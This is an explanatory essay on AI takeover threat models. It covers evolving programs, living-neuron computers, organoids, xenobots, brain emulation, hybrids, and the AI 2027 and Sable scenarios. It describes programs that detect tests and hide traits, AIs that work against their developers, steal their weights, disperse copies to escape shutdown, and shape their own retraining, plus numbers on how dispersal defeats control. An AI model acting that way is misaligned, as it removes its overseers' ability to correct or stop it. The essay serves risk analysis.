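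Both sides want to restrict self-replicating machines, but they disagree about how close the danger is. Boudry accepts that selection in the wild could produce machines with drives of their own, though he speaks of millions of generations, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues want reproduction to stay under complete human control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing affordable precautions. Boudry answers that precaution has downsides too, citing resistance to nuclear power and some vaccines.

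Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would need to measure when a system had moved from one scenario towards the other. Useful measures might include how many copies start without human approval and how much each copy inherits from the last. Digital copies are normally exact, so accidental mutations would be rare. Most variation would come from retraining, new instructions or deliberate changes, which leave more evidence than mutations do.

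### Evolution inside computers

For decades, researchers have watched programs evolve. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray started a simulated world called Tierra with a program of 80 instructions that copied itself. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved. They were too short to copy themselves, but they could run their neighbours' copying instructions. If an AI let its copies evolve, some might likewise live off the others' work. An AI that wanted a united army of copies would therefore have good reason to prevent them from changing.

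In another experiment, selective breeding failed to stop programs from evolving to reproduce faster. Charles Ofria, using a similar system called Avida, measured each mutant's speed in a separate test and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because programs had evolved that detected the test and stopped reproducing during it. When he made the test look like the ordinary environment, programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so some passed by luck. Although these programs were far too simple to intend anything, Ofria's control over which ones survived produced programs that passed his test but still reproduced faster.

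Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues found something similar with modern AI in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). They created populations of 20 agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency. An agent that ran out of money disappeared. Its replacement received a rewritten version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

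One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. An agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market charged one unit for each token written and did not penalise mistakes. Agents initially wrote about 309 tokens per problem, which would bankrupt them in the fifth round. By the end they wrote 160 and were right only 10% of the time. Instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" had spread, because agents that showed their working wrote more and so were charged more. In eight of ten runs, all of the final population descended from one original agent.

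Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third set of populations in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy moved from 38% to 67%, which could have been due to chance, so the way they rewrote instructions does not explain the collapse. Scheming does not explain it either, because they never told the agents about the payments and the agents had no memory. Selection for short answers also selected for bad ones, much as breeding dogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

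A real customer would usually notice an arithmetic service that was wrong nine times out of ten. The experiment is more worrying for work that customers can't easily check, such as long legal research or safety testing, where cheap and careless agents might spread for years. The experiment doesn't show that selection produces agents that seek power, since the winners in the token market were useless and quiet.

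Selection doesn't always reduce cooperation either. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which the more successful half of a population survived each generation and advised the next. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. The underlying model seems to have mattered at least as much as the selection, though the experiment had no comparison group without selection. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users tended to copy whichever AI assistants performed best. No single type of assistant took over, and the population kept fluctuating around a typical mix.

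*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such mixtures. In its model, aligned AI systems use some of their resources to serve people, while self-directed ones use everything to copy themselves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that good and bad years alternate. The number of aligned copies stays constant, while self-directed copies triple in a good year and fall to a tenth in a bad one. Over two years, an aligned lineage ends where it started and a self-directed one shrinks to 30% of its size. A lineage that began each year with half of each kind would double in the good year and fall to 55% in the bad one, leaving it 10% larger. Selection can therefore favour a mixture over either kind alone.

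In the model, selection also favours no alignment at all if the targeting of aligned behaviour is too inaccurate, even among AI lineages that cannot restore themselves after a disaster. Boudry is somewhat reassured that parasites in nature almost never wipe out their host populations. A parasite that did so would usually die with its hosts. An AI would face much the same restraint while it needed people to run power stations and chip factories, but not in a fully automated economy.

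## Living tissue and human–machine hybrids

Self-copying factories and evolving programs behave like organisms but contain no living parts. People also use the label "biological-like" for four quite different technologies that use living tissue or copy its structure. Neuron-based computers do some of their processing with brain cells grown on a chip. Engineered organisms are tiny bodies that researchers build from living cells, and most have no nerve cells. Brain–computer links connect a person's brain to a machine. Brain emulation would copy the structure of a brain into software that would run on silicon.

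### Neurons that learned Pong

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, made neuron-based computing famous with a video game. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew mouse and human neurons on chips covered with electrodes and connected them to a simulation of Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a ball. Each chip held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment. The game ran in a loop:

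1. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the position of the ball.
2. A computer measured activity elsewhere in the culture and moved the paddle up or down according to which region was more active.
3. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same short, regular signal. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

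The design is based on the free energy principle, a theory which implies that networks of neurons change their activity to make their input more predictable. If that is right, noise after a miss should work as a punishment.

In 399 sessions, Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the last fifteen. Neurons that received information about the ball kept it in play for longer as the session went on, but chips without cells, neurons without that information and a paddle that moved at random did not improve. Human neurons began worse than the controls and finished slightly ahead of mouse neurons. In another 486 sessions with varied feedback, cultures improved only with the regular signal after hits and the noise after misses, so information about the ball was not enough by itself.

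These controls are good evidence that the cells adapted, but scientists argued fiercely about what to call it. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter from 30 scientists, objected to the claim that the cells had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense. Their original paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which leaves open whether the cells felt anything. One expert told the Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' comments for journalists, that these were simple circuit responses, not science-fiction intelligence.

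An AI could be dangerous without feeling anything, but it would need to understand more than the movement of a ball. Kagan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that general intelligence made from living neurons might, in theory, arrive before AGI. Progress since then makes this look unlikely, because it is still hard to teach a culture something simple. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), a study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues had 26 cultures steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The cells received one signal if the smell of food was strongest in front, another if it was strongest to the left, and a third if it was strongest to the right or behind. The researchers tried 1,296 ways of turning the smell into electrical pulses, ran the experiment for more than 4,000 hours, and retested the 64 best settings. Twelve of the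 1,296 settings, about 1%, led to consistent learning.

With those settings, the cultures outperformed Deep Q-Networks, a standard type of learning program, over the same number of steps. But no test lasted more than 150 steps, and a computer can simulate that many in a fraction of a second, so a program could make up for a slow start with more practice. The neurons' advantage would be more useful in a robot learning in the physical world, where practice can't be sped up in the same way.

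### Organoids and rented neurons

Organoids, small balls of tissue grown from stem cells, resemble a developing brain more closely than the flat layers of cells in the Pong cultures. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), by Lena Smirnova and colleagues, proposed a research programme to compute with them. Scientists would connect organoids to sensors, to output devices and eventually to one another, then train them with feedback. The organoids the paper describes are under half a millimetre wide and have fewer than 100,000 cells. The programme's early target was about 10 million cells, while a human brain has some 86 billion neurons.

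Organoids are hard to enlarge because they have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from outside. Doubling an organoid's width multiplies its cells by eight but its surface by only four, so each patch of surface must supply twice as many cells. The tissue eventually starts to die. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) reports lifespans from about 100 days to 15 months or more.

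Memory is another difficulty. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, mouse organoids controlled a virtual cart to keep a pole balanced on it. ScienceAlert's *Scientists Grew Mini Brains, Then Trained Them to Solve an Engineering Problem* explains that the system compared the last five attempts with the average of the last twenty. If performance had dropped, an algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate based on what had helped before. Jacobs's *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem* reports that organoids with this coaching controlled the pole well in 46% of test cycles, more than ten times as often as those with random feedback or none. The improvement disappeared after about 45 minutes without activity. Some of the learning took place in the coaching algorithm, which ran on an ordinary computer.

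Organoids may do better in groups. *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026) describes an experiment in which three did significantly better than one at a Braille task, though scientists aren't sure why.

Customers can already buy or rent living neurons. Cortical Labs launched a computer called the CL1 in March 2025, at about $35,000 a unit. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* describes about 200,000 human neurons on a silicon chip, with life support that keeps them alive for up to six months. A site in Melbourne has 120 units, and a rack of 20 started up at the National University of Singapore in August 2026. If every unit holds 200,000 neurons, the two sites have 28 million, or about 0.03% of the number in a human brain. These neurons are split among 140 separate cultures, with no nerve fibres connecting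 them. The Singapore project may eventually grow to 1,000 units.

Most of the demand comes from medical research. Spichak (2026) reports in *Biocomputing* that some companies let outside researchers use their systems through the cloud, and that the Singapore team hopes to model brain diseases and test drugs. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* notes that nobody is yet presenting the CL1, which has played the video game Doom, as a direct replacement for ordinary servers. Neuron-based computers will therefore probably continue to exist, but there is little sign that companies are racing to make them generally intelligent.

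Some scientists want early limits on organoid research. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that 17 of them had called for worldwide oversight. One, Sergiu Pașca of Stanford University, wanted the rules to reflect what organoids actually are, and pointed to big claims by start-ups. Talavera and Ulmann expect stricter rules, perhaps even a ban on organoid computers, if researchers find that complex organoids are conscious.

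### Comparing neurons with silicon

The main argument for living computers is energy efficiency. Talavera and Ulmann cite estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second on about 20 watts. They compare this with Frontier, an American supercomputer that uses 24.6 megawatts, and conclude that the brain is between a thousand and a million times as efficient.

Frontier is the wrong comparison for AI, because its score measures very precise calculations that AI models don't need. The chip in the NEO home robot performs up to 2,070 trillion low-precision calculations a second. Nvidia, which makes the chip, gives its maximum power as 130 watts, so it can do about 16 trillion calculations per joule. The same estimates for the brain work out at 50 trillion to 50,000 trillion per joule. A brain would then be 3 to 3,000 times as efficient as the chip, so its advantage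 might be fairly small. A calculation is also only a rough equivalent of what a neuron does.

| | Living neurons | Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Signals per second | At most some hundreds per neuron | About 2 billion cycles in a processor |
| Signal speed | 10 to 100 metres a second | About 200,000 km a second in optical fibre |
| Calculations per joule | 50 trillion to 50,000 trillion (whole brain) | 16 trillion (NEO's chip) |
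| Time to make another | About 90 days to grow a mature culture, which then has to learn | 2.2 hours to send a trillion weights from an office |
| Working life | Up to six months in a CL1 | Years for a chip, and longer for stored weights |

A machine that runs on living neurons uses far more power per neuron than a brain does. The company puts each CL1 at about 25 watts, according to *A data centre rack running on living neurons* (Stan, 2026). That is 125 microwatts per neuron, roughly half a million times the brain's figure of about 0.23 billionths of a watt. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 430,000 units, which would draw 11 megawatts and cost $15 billion.

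Cortical Labs' chief executive has said that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator. This could be true of the cells alone, since 200,000 neurons need only about 50 microwatts at the brain's rate, but the pumps, heating and electronics presumably use nearly all of the system's energy. Larger systems could share that equipment among more neurons, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) notes that nobody has published a benchmark to support the energy claim. The number of neurons is also uncertain, since RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»*, a Russian news report, mentions another outlet's figure of about 800,000 per unit.

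Individual neurons are slow, but billions of them working at once can think quickly, as they do in the human brain. A more serious weakness is the difficulty of copying what a culture has learned. That learning is stored in the physical connections between its cells, and nobody can read them all out and rebuild them in another dish. Talavera and Ulmann describe organoids as candidates for "mortal computers", whose hardware and software are inseparable. Organoids also vary even when researchers grow them under the same conditions, so a setting that works with one may fail with the next.

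Training GPT-3, an early language model, took about 1,300 megawatt-hours, by one estimate that Talavera and Ulmann cite. A brain that runs on 20 watts for twenty years uses 3.5 megawatt-hours, about 370 times less, and learns to do many things that GPT-3 could not. But every new brain has to learn from scratch, so a thousand educated brains would use 3,500 megawatt-hours, whereas copies of GPT-3 need no further training.

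A neuron-based AI could not escape over the internet either, unless it first built a silicon version of itself. It would lose what it had learned when its cells died, and people could kill it by not feeding it. But investigators would no longer have a file of weights to examine, because a cell culture has none.

Unlike chips, living tissue can repair minor damage, and neurons can grow from ordinary blood cells, sugar and other common nutrients. In principle, a wholly living AI could survive without chip factories, as humans do. The CL1 is far from this. RTVI reports that technicians feed the cells every three days and that a mixer supplies carbon dioxide, oxygen and nitrogen. The unit also needs a silicon chip, so its owners depend on both a chip factory and a cell laboratory.

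The worrying case is future tissue that computes as efficiently as a brain. A thousand brains' worth of it would use 20 kilowatts, not much more than one server with eight high-end chips, and the satellite searches that find large data centres would miss it. Someone would first have to grow working blood vessels, keep large pieces of tissue alive for years and find a good way to teach them. In their review *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that relatively few peer-reviewed studies had shown meaningful information processing in brain-cell cultures.

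### Xenobots and living weapons

Engineered organisms are closer to living robots than to living computers. In 2020 Sam Kriegman and colleagues, at the University of Vermont and Tufts University, built the first xenobots from the skin and heart cells of frog embryos. A program tested thousands of simulated body shapes and kept those that moved best, and the researchers built some of them using tiny surgical tools. The xenobots were less than a millimetre wide, crawled along the bottom of a dish, closed up after being cut, and lived for about a week on the yolk inside their cells.

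In 2021 the same group reported xenobots that reproduced. The researchers placed balls of about 3,000 frog cells in a dish with many loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles, and the larger piles grew into new swimmers. The process usually ended after a generation or two. Using a computer program, the researchers found that C-shaped parents gathered cells better, which extended the process to four generations. But the offspring were round, so they did not inherit the improvement and natural selection could not build on it.

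These xenobots had no neurons and could reproduce only while people supplied frog cells. Other researchers have since made similar "anthrobots" from human windpipe cells. Anthrobots can live for up to two months, but they too exist only in laboratories. The intelligence in the 2020 and 2021 experiments came from the computer that chose the shapes. If an AI ever used such organisms, they would carry out its physical actions, as a drone or a robot arm would.

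The same is true of a disease designed by an AI. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter* (Garrett, 2024) mentions a deadly virus as one way a superintelligence might eliminate its makers. Such an AI would be using biology as a weapon but would itself still run on chips. The epidemic and the AI would have to be stopped separately, for example with a vaccine and by shutting down the AI's data centre. Evidence that language models can help people misuse biology is therefore a reason to worry about those models in any form, but it is not evidence that an AI made of living tissue would be dangerous.

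### Emulated brains

Brain emulation would remove the biggest weakness of living tissue, which is that it can't be copied as software can. Its advocates propose scanning a brain in enough detail to model how its neurons interact, then running the model on a computer. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Another team used that wiring in a simple simulation that correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding.

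A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Researchers at Harvard and Google needed 1.4 million gigabytes to store images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, images of a whole brain, which is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take up 1.7 trillion gigabytes. Better storage would help, but a wiring diagram also leaves out much of the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another and how that effect changes with experience.

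If emulation did work, the result would belong with single minds and groups of copies, since it would run on the same chips and spread in the same ways. Its goals would be different. An emulated person might care about other people, but might also be ambitious or cruel, and a company that emulated one ruthless employee could run ten thousand copies.

### Why Bostrom expected biology to lag

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared machine intelligence with brain emulation, biological improvement of humans and brain–computer links. He thought biological improvement could work, but not quickly. If parents chose embryos for higher intelligence in 2026, the children would not start work as researchers until almost 2050. Their neurons would be as slow as ours, and their brains would have to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Smarter people might also speed up research on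 machine intelligence, which could help it reach superintelligence before biologically improved humans do.

He was sceptical about implants too. Surgery can cause infection or bleeding, and a screen can already provide most of what a healthy person might want from an implant. The eyes already send the brain around ten million bits a second, so the difficult part is making sense of information. Each brain also stores what it has learned in its own pattern of connections, so nobody could simply load a language such as French into a brain.

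Events since 2014 mostly support him. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, put its first device, with 1,024 electrodes, into a person in January 2024 and had treated about twenty people by early 2026. These devices can greatly improve life for someone who is paralysed. The best speech implants of 2023 let people who had lost their speech produce 62 to 78 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150, so a healthy person would communicate with an AI faster by talking to it.

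### Hybrids of people and machines

Human–machine hybrids could still become dangerous before any neuron-based computer does, because the human half already exists. A person can open a bank account, sign a lease, walk into a chip factory and connect a cable, none of which an AI can do on its own. A hybrid would combine the person's legal standing and physical abilities with the AI's speed and knowledge.

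The person might also contribute judgement, at least for a while. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that included grandmasters with computers, largely because they were good at deciding which program to trust. Chess programs later became so strong that human advice rarely improved their play. If the same happens in planning, the person's judgement will become a burden. If a human took ten minutes to approve each step of a 100-step plan, the approvals would take almost 17 hours, a serious handicap against a rival that doesn't wait for them.

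A person's physical work and signature may stay useful to an AI for longer, but she can still change her mind or go to the police, like any other human helper. If she sets the goals herself, the danger is a human power grab using AI tools, not an AI takeover. But control can gradually pass to the AI. A director who approves all of an AI's suggestions without reading them has given up control, even though he signs each document.

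An employee who follows instructions from a phone all day can do everything for an AI that one with an implant can do, so most of the danger from hybrids is the danger from AI that uses people, or from networks of AI systems and firms. Garrett doubts that an AI would see any long-term advantage in merging with biology, because living bodies need complicated maintenance, process information slowly, decline quickly and do badly in harsh environments. His reasons are persuasive if the AI already controls its own factories, but they matter less before then, when it would still need people to run them.

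An implant would create a new kind of threat if it could change what a person wants. More than 200,000 people have received deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease and other conditions, and in some of them the stimulation has caused mania or unusually impulsive behaviour. These side effects are crude, and no one knows how to use a stimulator to make a person loyal to a cause. If somebody learned how, an AI could have human helpers who would not quit. However, it would first have to persuade a great many people to have brain surgery, and paying people to help would be much easier.

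## Whether the forms are rivals or stages of one path

An AI that pays people this year might control robots next year and its own factories a few years later. If one system can take several forms in turn, it could be a mistake to ask which is most dangerous. Bostrom's claim that any kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others supports this view.

A single stage of a takeover matters more if an AI has no way around it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover needs four stages and each has an 80% chance of succeeding. The takeover then has a 41% chance of succeeding, and halving the chance at any one stage halves the total. But if there are two independent ways through a stage, each with an 80% chance, the AI gets through that stage 96% of the time, and completely blocking one way only lowers this to 80%. Defenders should therefore worry most about forms that an AI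 can't replace with something else.

### Two scenarios

Two works from 2025 describe such a path in detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the ending where AI takes over, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a series of models named Agent-1 to Agent-5. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about Sable, a model made by a fictional company called Galvanic. The table traces both stories, with the details about Sable taken from the chapter summaries in SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

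| Step | What does the thinking | What does the acting | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 | Software and research reports | Permission, chips and electricity |
| *AI 2027*: December 2027 | 400,000 copies of Agent-5 with a shared memory | Officials who take its advice | Nearly all physical work |
| *AI 2027*: 2028 | The same group | Building workers, then robots | Construction and formal approval |
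| *AI 2027*: 2029 to 2030 | Consensus-1, a successor to the American and Chinese AIs | Robot factories, drones and engineered diseases | Nothing essential |
| Sable: the test | One mind on 200,000 chips | Answers to mathematical problems | Chips, electricity and further training |
| Sable: the escape | A hidden copy on 2,000 chips, and copies at customers' firms | People it pays, tricks or befriends | Laboratories, power and repairs |
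| Sable: the epidemic | Copies on almost every AI chip in the world | Doctors and factories, then androids | Less and less, as androids replace the dead |
| Sable: superintelligence | One mind that has redesigned itself | Self-copying molecular machines | Nothing |

Agent-4 never tries to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain is going to let it design the next model. Its copies think about 50 times as fast as a person. They don't mind being switched off, because that happens constantly in their work, but the group tries to preserve itself, much as a company does. When researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and it designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests.

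Agent-5 then gains power mostly by being useful. It gives officials excellent advice and convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI convinces Beijing of the same about America. Both countries set up special zones where AI plans the factories and directs human builders through their phones and smart glasses. The rival AIs strike a bargain and get their governments to replace them with Consensus-1. By 2030 the robots no longer need people, and people have become an obstacle to them.

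Sable's story is much more dramatic. Galvanic tests the model overnight, and it becomes more capable as it uses more chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video version, quotes the book's comparison with "200,000 brains sharing memories". Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on that night's reasoning, so it repeats the thoughts it wants later versions to have. Customers then run copies of Sable, which begin to coordinate, steal the weights and set up a hidden copy.

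Sable's weights take up eight terabytes, which would take about 18 hours to send over an office connection of one gigabit a second. The hidden copy also has only a hundredth of the chips that Sable used during the test, so escape presumably makes it less intelligent. It can't train itself to be smarter, because training might change its goals. Sable gets more chips by causing an epidemic of cancers. People give it nearly all the world's AI chips so that it can design personalized cures, and they build androids to replace the dead. Three years after the test, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve them safely.

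### Where the stories agree

In both scenarios, the planning happens in data centres at least until the last stage. Robots carry out the plans but don't make them, and biology supplies weapons but not computers. Both AIs wait until machines can keep the electricity on before getting rid of people. In *AI 2027*, people give authority to a group of AI copies, while Sable is a single AI that escapes.

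This agreement is only weak evidence, because the writers belong to the same small field. *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), a review of the book, remarks that most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of Yudkowsky in some way. Detailed stories also tend to feel more likely than they are, since every added detail is another thing that could turn out differently.

Critics of Sable's story dispute the AI's sudden improvement. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, complained on Astral Codex Ten that getting much smarter by adding chips was an "extra unjustified assumption". He thought this assumption turned a world where rival AIs improve over years into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. Collier objected that the book barely defends such a jump, although Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on one. A critic in the discussion of *Contra Collier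 on IABIED* replied that Sable still acquires the ability and desire to escape, and does so overnight.

AI in Context's video suggests that the plot doesn't need one giant mind. Its Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in words, as present models do. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the details are illustrations and only the ending is a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they slowed the middle of the story so that readers could follow it. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have jumped from the test to superintelligence. Without the middle, the story doesn't need androids or human helpers, but it depends even more on the self-improvement that critics find unsupported.

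*AI 2027* has weak steps too. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, which gives OpenBrain's model unusual influence. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, drops this assumption and places two competitors only a month behind. *AI 2027* also has factories making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. By one estimate, which assumed that human engineers stayed in charge, 5 to 10 million humanoids a year was plausible only by the end of 2030. Superintelligent managers might do better, but they would still have to wait for concrete to set and machine tools to arrive.

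The final attack also assumes that people have poor defences. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) puts much of his hope in defensive technology, which ought to improve along with the means of attack. This is a good objection if many independent groups build the defences, but it is much weaker in the scenario, where Consensus-1 would design them and could leave a gap.

### One site or twenty

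Yudkowsky and Soares would say that an AI's capability and goals determine the outcome, whatever form it takes. They compare a superintelligence with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves, and in their view an AI's form is just one of its moves. Goals clearly matter more than form in one respect, because an AI that willingly shuts down on request is no threat however many copies it has.

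The chess comparison is limited because both players begin with the same pieces, while an AI's starting resources depend partly on its form. A chess program that started without its queen and rooks could lose to a much weaker player.

An AI is harder to stop if it runs at many sites and can recover from any one of them. Consider two equally capable AIs with the same hostile goals, one running at a single site and the other at 20. If each attempt to close a site had a 95% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, people would stop the first AI 95% of the time but would close all 20 of the second AI's sites only 36% of the time.

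People also have to decide to try to stop the AI. If there is a 90% chance that they decide in time, they stop the confined AI 86% of the time and the dispersed one 32% of the time, a difference of more than 50 percentage points. If the chance is 10%, the figures are 9.5% and 3.6%, a difference of about 6 points. The AI's form therefore matters most when people are ready to act. In *AI 2027*, people could still have "pulled the plug" in December 2027, but Agent-5 made sure that nobody in charge wanted to.

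If an AI is confined, people also have less drastic options than cutting the power. They can freeze its memory, compare answers from copies that can't see each other's responses, or retrain it. If it is dispersed, they need everyone who hosts it to cooperate, and some hosts may be foreign governments.

The scenario from AI Futures Project follows one AI from the first situation to the second. Agent-4 fears that OpenBrain will discover its disloyalty, but it treats escape as a last resort because it would have little computing power, no powerful allies and no alibi if caught. Instead, it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. In China it joins forces with Deep-1, another disloyal AI, and together they run as hundreds of thousands of copies. When the American president orders a shutdown, OpenBrain can obey, but the order doesn't affect the copies in China, which the American government doesn't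 know about.

The Chinese company later freezes Agent-4 as well, but the model first sends its weights to cryptocurrency farms and small data centres around the world. It then publishes them on so many websites that nobody can remove them all, and offers its services to governments afraid of being left behind. Each move makes Agent-4 harder to stop, but it also gives up the computing power it had at OpenBrain and has to bargain for more.

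It is therefore hard to assume that both AIs are equally capable. An AI that leaves a large data centre usually loses access to chips, while one that stays can become capable enough to leave later under better conditions. People's advantage over a confined AI may last only as long as they can keep it confined. This is why the sequence Cotra fears, in which hidden agents first take over the company that made them, is dangerous.

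### The mind or the weapon

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) makes a different argument against the emphasis on capability. John Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes a central system, which has some degree of intelligence, from the peripheral systems through which it changes the world, such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology and even words. A superintelligence connected to no peripheral systems could not harm anyone, and an asteroid can cause a catastrophe without any intelligence.

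Sotos gives Stalin as an example. Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security services allowed him to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, which he could not have done in Switzerland. Sotos concludes that people should concentrate on limiting the weapons. But Stalin's career also supports the opposite view, because he spent years manoeuvring to gain control of those services. A central system that is good at acquiring peripheral systems is dangerous even if it starts with few.

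Sotos thinks the nearer danger is a malicious person using a "savant", his term for software that greatly outperforms humans in only one or a few fields. Pocket calculators and programs that predict protein shapes are both savants. Savants could make biological weapons easier to design, so many more people could try.

He supports this with a calculation. If *N* people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any given year, the median time that civilisation lasts is

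ln 0.5 / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking each year, the median time until the first attack would be 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more likely to attack than one of them would shorten this by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, adding it would shorten the median by less than seven hours.

The striking result comes from assuming that a superintelligence is about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he treats as equal to adding 50,000 people. By his formula, that would cut civilisation's median survival time from 231 years to about 13. Such a superintelligence would make little difference only if people were already an enormous danger. He counts 180,000 people who wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008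 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, the median would be just under four years without the superintelligence and three with it.

Those numbers would have given civilisation about a 39% chance of lasting from August 2021 to late 2026, so its survival is not strong evidence against them. But writing papers about genetics is a poor measure of whether someone could end civilisation. Sotos is also measuring a different threat from takeover, because a plague that destroyed civilisation would probably leave neither people nor an AI in control.

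His best argument is that even a clever plan may need equipment that takes months or years to make, leaving what he calls a vulnerability window in which people can interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares answer such arguments in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, where they consider securing the internet and the laboratories that make DNA. They expect a superintelligence to find another way, perhaps by founding a religion or buying robots to build a secret laboratory. They may be right about a superintelligence, but Sable takes three years to become one. Until then it depends on other people's laboratories and chips, so better security could delay or expose it.

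### How distant superintelligence looks in late 2026

Sotos called the danger from superintelligence speculative and put savants first. He reasoned that a superintelligence must by definition excel at biology, so software that excels at biology has to exist by the time a superintelligence does. The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how long the gap will be. The gap is a good reason to deal with savants first only if it is long, say fifty years rather than two.

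Progress since 2021 has made a long gap look much less likely. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview can complete 16-hour tasks about half the time. *AI 2027* cites an earlier METR finding that the length of such tasks had been doubling about every four months since 2024. At that rate, tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours would be seven doublings, or 28 months, away, in the second half of 2028. A model that succeeded at such tasks half the time might still be far from superintelligent, and the trend could slow. *AI 2027* itself moved its median date for a superhuman programmer back by a year and a half in July 2025. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, but it's no longer safe to plan as if it were generations away.

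The line between savants and general AI has also become less clear. Companies now sell general models that can write software, look for security flaws and answer questions about biology. Sotos expected that, for the time being, the malice would come from a human, but in July 2026 hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Those agents weren't superintelligent, and no malicious person was using them, so they don't fit either of his main categories.

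His warning about people still stands. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, AI in the scenario masters hacking before biological weapons. This might give governments time to prepare, but the scenario leaves open whether a lucky terrorist could benefit from an earlier model. Outside testers in the scenario modify a cheap model called Agent-3-mini and find that it could guide amateurs in designing a biological weapon. The public is fairly safe while the model stays on OpenBrain's servers, where it refuses such requests. If terrorists stole its weights, the government thinks they would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Keeping the weights secure would therefore protect people from Sotos's human attacker as well as from an AI that tried to spread.
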